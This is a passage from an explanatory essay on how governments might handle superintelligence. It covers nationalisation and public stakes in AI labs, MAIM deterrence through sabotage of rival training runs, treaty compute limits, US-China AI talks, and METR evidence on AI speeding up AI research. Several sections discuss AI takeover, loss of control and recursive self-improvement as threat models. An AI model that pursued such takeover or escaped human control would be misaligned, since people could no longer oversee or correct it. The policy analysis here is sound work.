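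This is mainly a plan to pay private companies to move faster, despite its name. Neither measure establishes who would own the resulting model, guard it or have the power to stop its release, which were Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a government project. The commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, but adds that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched people would meet the first part of the definition but not the second, so it is unclear when the race would be over.

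The evidence for a race was also thin. The commission heard 59 expert witnesses at six public hearings, one of them on emerging technologies, and received classified briefings. The introduction to its report lists AI with chips, aircraft, batteries and robots among the industries that China wants to dominate. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's finding that the two countries are "neck and neck", but that finding covers advanced technologies in general, and the leader varies by technology. Critics pointed out that the full report, which is nearly 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only where it recommended racing to build it.

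Evidence that China supports its AI industry may justify supporting the American one, but to justify an emergency programme, the commission needed to show that China was trying to build AGI in particular, or that the United States should build it quickly even if China was not trying to. Congress has not created the programme.

### An allied partnership

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States should share the work with allies by leading a partnership of companies and democratic governments in Europe, East Asia, Canada and Australia. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with suppliers in several allied countries. Governments that contributed more got more access to the technology. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

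The partnership would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and using them to train one leading model. If the pilot went well, the members would pay for larger models, then absorb the remaining private and national projects, and finally seek agreements with rival states.

Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities. In the table, 1 is best and 3 is worst.

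| Quality | Private | Purely national | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven qualities. A purely national project beats private development on only three, and the two tie at 16 points when the ranks are added up, compared with 10 for the allied project (lower is better). This total is crude because it gives every quality equal weight, and feasibility should count for more, since a partnership that never forms has none of the other advantages. But even this supporter of government involvement gives little reason to prefer a purely American project to private labs, unless theft is the main concern.

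Belfield gives three reasons for including allies. The first is that the largest computing clusters might eventually cost more than any company could pay, as he thought when he wrote in September 2024. This reason is now somewhat weaker, because investors have proved willing to pay a great deal, as Anthropic's very large computing agreements show.

Allies also have resources the United States lacks. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines, TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. If Washington excluded these countries, they could build a rival project together, or at least slow the American one by withholding supplies. Belfield doubts they would go that far, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China.

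His most distinctive argument is that including allies would make a project less frightening to rivals. A president could secretly order a national project to attack a rival, but would find it harder to hide such a plan from several partner governments. The partners would also have to tell one another about planned training runs and safety tests. They could share some of this information with China to reassure it, without revealing how the models work.

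The plan's weakness is that the allies would have little formal power. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and only consult the others, since requiring unanimity could cause deadlock. The main computers would be in the United States. A partner that disagreed could leave but could not take the model or its past contributions with it.

Aschenbrenner's own example of an alliance, the Quebec Agreement of 1943, is a discouraging precedent. Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic bombs against other countries without each other's consent, but after the war the United States stopped sharing the technology, although British scientists had helped develop it. Countries that supplied chips to an AI project would have somewhat more leverage, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years and the project would need new ones. A country that had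 contributed only researchers and money would have much less.

### Nationalisation for democratic reasons

People on the left have proposed public ownership without appealing to a race with China. In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the labs' founders promised to protect the public from corporate AI and then built ordinary corporations. They also doubt that the business can last, because a leading model costs a great deal to train, loses its lead within months and competes with free models that are only slightly worse.

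Schneier and Sanders propose that if investors gave up on the AI companies, the government would divide each one in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Public utilities would run the computers and charge regulated prices, much as they do for water or electricity. The new agencies could publish their models, refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data and stop competing to build AGI. Schneier and Sanders point to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as evidence that governments can do this work.

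Aschenbrenner wants the state to take charge because he thinks superintelligence is near and the race for it matters more than anything else, while Schneier and Sanders want this partly to end that race. A government that nationalised the labs would have to choose between these aims, because it could not both publish its best models and keep them from China.

The plan is meant for a crash, which has not happened so far. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported, and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day. OpenAI was reportedly valued at $1.4 trillion in September, so buying both would cost more than half of the federal government's annual revenue. Their valuations could still fall, and both companies spend enormous sums.

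Even after a crash, the plan has a problem with pay. Schneier and Sanders consider the companies valuable mainly for their talented researchers, yet they would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave. If the best staff went to Google or abroad, taxpayers would be left with computers and ageing models. The government would also take on the running costs. OpenAI projected in internal documents that it would lose $14 billion in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. That one lab's loss equals about 7% of the $200 billion that Congress spends on all research and development. Schneier and Sanders say that free models are already almost as good, so the government might get more for its money by paying universities to improve those.

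In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over AI companies without waiting for a crash or paying for them. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, and calls its ownership a question of sovereignty. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Ackerman asks why a private company should be free to take that risk for everyone else.

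Ackerman wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensation. The law does not allow this. The act's original power to requisition property required compensation and lapsed in 1953, and even under a new law, the Fifth Amendment would require payment. Ackerman mainly wants to persuade the American left to consider taking over industries, so the legal objection may not trouble him much. But if Hubinger's estimate is right, it is an argument for stopping the work, whoever owns the companies. Ackerman also complains that AI companies are becoming part of the security state, but confiscation would give that state full ownership of them.

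### A public fund for AI shares

Bernie Sanders proposed a less drastic form of ownership in June 2026. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Columbia Gorge News reports that large companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations.

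Sanders's main argument is that AI companies trained their models on books, songs, photographs and conversations that millions of people created. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* quotes Sam Altman saying much the same about where AI's knowledge comes from. This is a good reason to pay the public something, but it does not justify setting the share at half, or giving all of it to Americans when much of the material came from other countries.

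Sanders expects the fund to hold about $7 trillion in shares and pay out 5% a year, which Newsday reports would give every American more than $1,000. That figure is correct, since a $350 billion payout split among roughly 340 million people is about $1,030 each. But a fund that owned half of each company would hold $7 trillion only if the companies were worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth less than a quarter of that, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies, probably the AI businesses of the largest technology firms.

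The fund is also meant to give the public control. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the commission would block decisions that hurt Americans and push for ones that help them. The public would get as many board seats as the other shareholders, according to Fortune (2026).

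Public ownership could make the race between American labs less dangerous. In Gan's model, a lab refuses to slow down mainly because it fears losing the prize to a competitor. A public fund that owned half of every American lab would have little reason to care which one won. But the other shareholders, the managers and foreign labs would still care.

Paying dividends could undermine this control. Labs that lose money have no profits to distribute, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay people. If it sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. It could lose its power to block decisions almost immediately. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence creates another conflict, because investors value these companies partly for the powerful systems that the ban would stop them from building.

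Roll Call judged the bill to create the fund unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It has not passed, and if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Trump's interest and OpenAI's offer

Some people who reject most of Sanders's politics also support public shareholding. On 5 June 2026, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and make the public partners in the AI revolution. His administration had already taken stakes in companies in other industries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) counts 30 announced federal investments worth $26.7 billion in total, including 10% of Intel.

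OpenAI encouraged the idea of a government stake. Altman had privately suggested one to officials before Sanders announced his plan, Lichtenberg reports. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes the offer as a donation of 1% to 5% to a public wealth fund. Altman also wanted other leading AI companies to give 5%, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, PYMNTS reports. The talks do not appear to have produced a deal.

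Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, suspects that OpenAI offered the government a stake in order to buy protection. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), he describes the stake as a cut Trump would take in return for leaving the companies alone. The offer was well timed, since OpenAI needs officials' goodwill. A gift of shares would also make the government slightly richer whenever the company's value rose, which is awkward for officials who may have to delay its products.

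### What a 5% stake would buy

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion. If the government sold it at that price and divided the money equally, each American would get a one-time payment of about $125. If it instead paid out 5% of the stake's value every year, as Sanders's fund would, each person would get about $6 a year. At the higher valuation that OpenAI reportedly sought in September, these amounts would be about $206 and $10.

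The stake would give the government even less power. Suppose the government holds 5 of 100 shares, each share carries one vote, and a proposal needs more than 50 votes to pass. The government can change the result only if 46 to 50 of the other 95 votes are in favor.

Shareholders also rarely vote on the most important decisions, such as when to release a model. Managers make those decisions, and directors supervise them. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation has had the right to appoint the directors since the company's 2025 reorganisation. Even a large shareholder can have little say. The US government became Intel's largest shareholder in 2025 but got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By contrast, a single special share in U.S. Steel was enough for the administration to keep the Illinois plant open.

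| Public holding in OpenAI | Value at $852 billion | One-time payment per person if sold | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ordinary shares | $42.6 billion | About $125 | Decides only very close shareholder votes |
| 50% of ordinary shares | $426 billion | About $1,250 | Can block an ordinary shareholder decision but cannot pass one alone |
| One special share, as in U.S. Steel | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Can veto whatever decisions the agreement lists |

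A government that wants control should therefore negotiate for specific powers or pass a law; the size of its stake matters much less. Lichtenberg reports that David Sacks opposes both kinds of ownership because he fears a "corporate-government fusion" that could lead to Chinese-style social control. His warning applies more to a veto or a 50% stake than to OpenAI's offer, which would give officials almost no formal say.

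A government that mainly wants money would find it simpler to raise corporate tax than to take stakes in companies. The federal corporate tax already takes 21% of a company's taxable profits. A 5% stake would entitle the public to 5% of the remaining 79%, bringing its total share to about 25%. Raising the tax rate by four percentage points would bring in roughly the same amount, and it would apply to every profitable company, including those that did not volunteer a stake.

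Unlike a profits tax, shares could benefit the public before a lab earned anything, because their price reflects profits that investors expect many years from now. The public would also keep its claim if the lab later moved its profits abroad, but it would share the losses if investors' expectations turned out to be wrong. Taxpayers would lose only a hoped-for gain if the stake had been a gift, but they would have paid for a bailout if the government had bought it with public money.

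## The case for using state power to slow or stop the race

Advocates of restraint agree with Leopold Aschenbrenner that the highest level of the state should handle superintelligence. But they want the state to prevent anyone, at home or abroad, from building it before researchers know how to control it.

Governments could threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects, or negotiate limits and check that everyone keeps to them. Both options carry serious risks, so the case for restraint depends on showing that a race would be worse.

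### The premises of a race

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is too dangerous to enter if its supporters' own assumptions are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, that states care most about their own survival, and that states understand what superintelligence could do.

The military assumption holds only if superintelligence would produce a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by making it possible to destroy all of a rival's missiles before launch. The argument does not apply to a country that only wants better AI for its economy and armed forces, because that goal does not depend on the assumption. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological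 lead without racing to superintelligence.

### The danger of war

If China learned that the United States was about to build AI that would make China's nuclear deterrent useless, Katzke and Futerman think it might attack American data centres or chip factories first. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. In a war game they cite, players who were behind in the race regularly went to war. Players face no real consequences, so the game is weak evidence of what governments would do.

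Whether an attack would be rational depends on the odds. Suppose China thinks the American project has a 30% chance of succeeding, and considers American domination as bad as nuclear war. An attack that worked half the time would cut the chance of domination to 15%. The attack would be worth the risk if its chance of starting a nuclear war were below about 18%. So the premises show that an attack could make sense, but not that it is likely.

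Secrecy might prevent an attack, but a national project this large would be hard to hide because of its buildings, power use and staff. A rival might also hold back if it could steal the results. The near-perfect security that Aschenbrenner wants would stop the project from losing its lead to foreign spies, but it would also give their governments more reason to attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could undermine nuclear stability even if nobody built superintelligence. Better analysis of intelligence data could reveal where submarines and mobile missiles are. Governments that feared losing these weapons would keep them on higher alert. Faster military decisions would also leave leaders less time to call one another in a crisis.

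### Loss of control and democracy

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of superintelligence, but they argue that the danger is greater if the premises of a race are true. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A sudden leap in power would probably require recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. Researchers would then have very little time to develop controls for each new version.

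The premises establish how severe the danger would be, but not how likely it is. Someone could accept every premise and still favour a race because they expect AI to solve the control problem as quickly as it creates it, but the country's survival would then depend on that expectation being correct.

Superintelligence would also give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. A race would require speed and secrecy, leaving little room for public oversight. Supporters of a race therefore could not assume that an American victory would keep democracy safe. Americans might still see racing as the lesser evil if, for example, a Chinese victory had a 90% chance of ending American democracy and an American victory had a 40% chance.

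The premises make a good case for restraint if both governments also think that superintelligence would be hard to control. A government that is confident it could control superintelligence has a lot to gain by building it while its rival holds back. A treaty would have to guard against that government in particular.

### Why aligned AI would not be enough

Supporters of a race often expect technical research to solve the alignment problem, meaning that AI would do what its developers or users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes and argue that alignment would directly prevent only one of them, a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with human values. The other four could still happen:

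- A person or group could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A state could go to war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- One disruption after another could weaken societies until they collapsed.
- Competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to AI, until they no longer controlled their own institutions.

If each of the five risks had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Perfect alignment would eliminate one of them, which would lower that chance only to about 19%. The real risks are probably not independent, and obedient AI might make misuse more likely. Reducing most of the remaining risks requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which governments cannot create as fast as companies can train models.

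Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that safety research should be judged by how much researchers learn before the next, more dangerous model arrives. They are replying to the objection that slowing AI would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers might have six months with each generation instead of a year. Tests would also be much less useful, because a developer that cannot risk stopping gains little from learning that its model is dangerous.

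A state might still want to race if its rival were certain to race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave that case open because they think no rival is certain to race, and that one state racing would encourage others to do the same. In 2025 they denied that a race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump now says beating China is what matters most in the AI race, which makes their 2025 claim harder to defend. However, private companies still pay for most of the work.

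### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states could restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time and now leads AI at Meta. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

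Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each major power threatens to disable any rival project that might soon let its owner dominate the others. A state could start with covert sabotage, such as getting an insider to corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the project's computers or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. If every government expects its rivals to succeed in disabling such a project, none has much reason to fund one.

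Under nuclear deterrence, states keep their weapons and face retaliation only if they use them. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has to prevent the dangerous system from being built, so sabotage that comes too late fails. Each state therefore needs to know how close its rivals are to building a superintelligence, and whether a particular data centre is training one or an ordinary product. It also needs to believe that its own projects are vulnerable to sabotage.

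*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that this requires labs to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but open enough for foreign governments to monitor and sabotage their work. Few governments would choose this combination, and most proposals for a national project aim for the opposite.

### Doubts about MAIM

One danger is that a government could mistake a harmless foreign training run for a bid for superintelligence. If it watches 20 such runs a year and has a 5% chance of misjudging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 64%. Responding with a quiet hack might do little damage, but responding with missiles could start a war.

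Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that missiles might become the only effective threat. Labs will probably improve their security, and AI may help them find and fix software flaws before foreign hackers can use them. Cyberattacks have seldom had a large impact, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. But a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. A government that doubted the threat might continue its project and provoke an attack.

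Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make a related criticism in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so it is unclear when a state should act. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model, and developers may learn to spread training across many small sites, which would leave saboteurs with no obvious target.

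Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that states do not need perfect information, because leading labs already leak so much to foreign spies. They would draw the line at AI that can do AI research without human help, which should come before superintelligence. They also argue that the alternatives are worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually allowing inspections.

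The argument about spies works only while labs are easy to penetrate, and the US government is trying to make them more secure. A line drawn at automated research is clearer than one drawn at superintelligence. But AI will probably take over research gradually, and satellite images can't show how much of the work humans still do.

The case for MAIM is more convincing when it is compared with the alternatives. States might also attack one another's data centres in a race, with even less agreement about what would provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether MAIM or a race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war. They think deterrence deserves more study, mainly as a way to gain time.

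### What a treaty would count

A treaty needs something inspectors can count, and compute is the obvious choice. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to spot the largest data centres without revealing anything rivals could not already learn. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could provide further evidence.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, proposed a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. That is a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's order required companies to report. The treaty would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

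If each chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the training limit, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 would take about 28 hours. Inspectors could therefore ignore a small university computer, but they would have to find every large cluster.

The limit would also have to fall over time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁴ a little over four years from now. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict some research. These restrictions are probably the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can develop a better algorithm without a large data centre.

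### Inspection and secrecy

Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but a state will refuse inspections that could also reveal how to attack it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that agreement is easiest when inspectors can readily tell military from civilian technology and when the technology is not already in use throughout the armed forces and the economy.

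AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would pass them, because nobody uses it yet and a project to build it would look different from most civilian work. States could also keep their training centres away from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would not need to visit the military sites.

This seems too optimistic. Private labs already train the largest models for ordinary customers, and the same data centre can produce a better coding assistant or a step towards superintelligence. A limit on one would often limit the other, so governments would have to give up part of a valuable industry to get a treaty.

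Verification does not have to be perfect. If satellites, informants and chip monitors each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a secret project, it would escape all three only one time in eight. A government should be willing to accept more uncertainty about verification the more it fears a race.

### If one state cheats

Katzke and Futerman rely mainly on governments' self-interest for enforcement. They argue that a government that understands the dangers would not want to build superintelligence in secret, and that being caught doing so would restart the race.

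Restarting the race might not be enough to counter a state that cheats. If a secret project needs 12 months to succeed, inspectors find it after eight, and the other side then needs six months to build its own system, the cheating state would win by two months. To prevent that, the other side would have to stop the project rather than try to overtake it.

Economic sanctions are the usual penalty for breaking a treaty, but a state that expected to dominate the world within months might ignore them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for anything stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of such a conflict may be enough to deter cheating.

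A treaty enforced this way relies on the same final threat as MAIM, but it is safer. The parties would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden, and inspectors could investigate a false alarm before anyone attacked.

### Four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. MIRI's preferred scenario begins with an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would later use it to halt frontier work until researchers could be justifiably confident that continuing was safe, which might take decades. A government that doubts the danger could still support building the off switch as insurance.

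| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful regime or values become permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private labs | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are MIRI's own judgements and reflect its belief that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. Many experts consider that much less likely. But even without the loss-of-control column, no other scenario is rated better than the halt on any of the remaining risks.

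The ratings omit the drawbacks of a halt, which MIRI lists separately. A halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay AI's benefits, and would not be a complete strategy, since governments would still have to decide how to resume development. If a halt delayed a cure for a disease by ten years, people whom the cure could have saved would die in the meantime. A government also could not choose this scenario on its own, because it depends on agreement among rivals.

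### The US-China talks of 2026

No government has yet accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, and their governments planned to hold their first AI talks under the Trump administration that September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

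When Xi visited the White House in September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. Trump was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two governments then published matching commitments, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text called it AI. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A model breaking into a foreign company's computers might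 qualify, and so might the theft of a model's weights.

Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But the dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they still disagree over AI regulation, which Trump warned could hamper innovation. But they agreed on some basic safeguards, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they also planned an action plan for "strategic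 stability".

Bessent described the most specific result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions, neither of which limits what AI a country may build. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would still allow it to carry out smaller ones on its own.

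Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent describes it, covers far more weapons but is much less definite.

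The September commitments could still reduce the danger of a mistake. A government that suspected a rival of building superintelligence could use the channel to ask about it before attempting sabotage. If the two countries shared their testing methods, they might also come to agree on how dangerous advanced AI is, which would make a treaty easier to negotiate.

The two countries are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department acted to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was developing its own. That could make a future treaty harder to verify, since inspectors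 would have to count chips from Chinese factories as well as from TSMC. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The proposed American ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further than the talks. It would ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development, and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

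The United States would begin its ban before other countries had agreed to one. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind needs about a year to catch up after the leader stops. If China were that far behind and kept racing, American diplomats would have roughly a year to negotiate an international ban before China took the lead.

Stopping first could help the United States convince China of its restraint, because idle data centres are better evidence than a promise. This would matter if China were racing mainly out of fear of the United States, but if it wanted superintelligence regardless, an American ban would only help it win.

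The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches humans across a broad range of tasks, which makes the bill easier to attack as a ban on existing products. Reason reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line in close to the same place. The narrower ban would leave most current products legal, but Congress would have to decide how much of the research humans must still do, and inspectors would need access to the labs to check. The broader bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

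## Does the first state to build the most capable AI keep its advantage?

If an American ban let China lead for a few months, the damage would depend on what China could do with the lead. It might gain lasting power over other countries, or only some extra sales and prestige.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls lasting power of this kind a decisive strategic advantage. By his 2014 definition, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, a state has one if its technology and other strengths are enough for "complete world domination". AI would give the leading state such an advantage only if its lead was large, lasted long enough to use, and could be turned into power over other states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats keeping a lead and converting it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges for an American project.

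Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, as if building it were enough to meet all three conditions for that advantage. But if each condition had a 60% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be about 22%. A government might still prepare for a 22% chance of foreign domination, but it would have less reason to accept large risks to avoid it.

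### How a lead could grow

In most industries, followers tend to catch up because copying is easier than inventing. Recursive self-improvement could instead let a small lead grow without further human help, because each new AI would write code, design experiments and find better training methods faster than the last.

The table compares two cases in which the leader starts six months ahead, meaning that its rival needs six months at today's speed to reach the leader's present position. Progress is measured in months of work at today's speed. In the first case, both sides continue at that speed. In the second, the rival continues at that speed, but the leader's speed doubles at the end of every three months.

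| Months from now | Gap if both keep today's speed | Leader's progress if it accelerates | Rival's progress | Gap if the leader accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 6 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| 12 | 6 | 51 | 12 | 39 |

After a year, the rival would need more than three years at its own speed to reach the leader's position. By then the leader would be much further ahead.

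The rival might accelerate too. If it reaches the leader's starting point six months from now and then follows the same path, its progress a year from now will be 15 and the gap will be 36. It will still be only six months behind, because the leader's progress was also 15 half a year earlier. If the leader then ran out of improvements, the rival would draw level six months later. Acceleration can therefore make the leader far superior for a short time without giving it a permanent lead.

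### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by "time horizon". It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long these professionals take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

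The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

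However, a doubled time horizon does not mean that research goes twice as fast. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score most of them. Real research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the models are improving at this work. METR rated the best recent ones "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

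Data from inside the labs suggests that AI can do much less unaided than METR's trend implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a forecast based on that trend with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their own work. The forecast implies that by September a leading model could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" automate the organisation.

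AI can greatly speed up research without doing all of it. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

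Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. If the information is that useful to competitors, part of Anthropic's lead depends on secrets that a spy or a departing employee could pass on.

If a lab that is six months ahead works at twice its rival's speed for a year, it makes 24 months of progress while the rival makes 12, and its lead grows from 6 months to 18. At 1.3 times the rival's speed, the lead would grow to about 10 months, and at 3 times, to 30. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with rival labs. If rivals are gaining as much from AI, the lead in calendar time need not grow.

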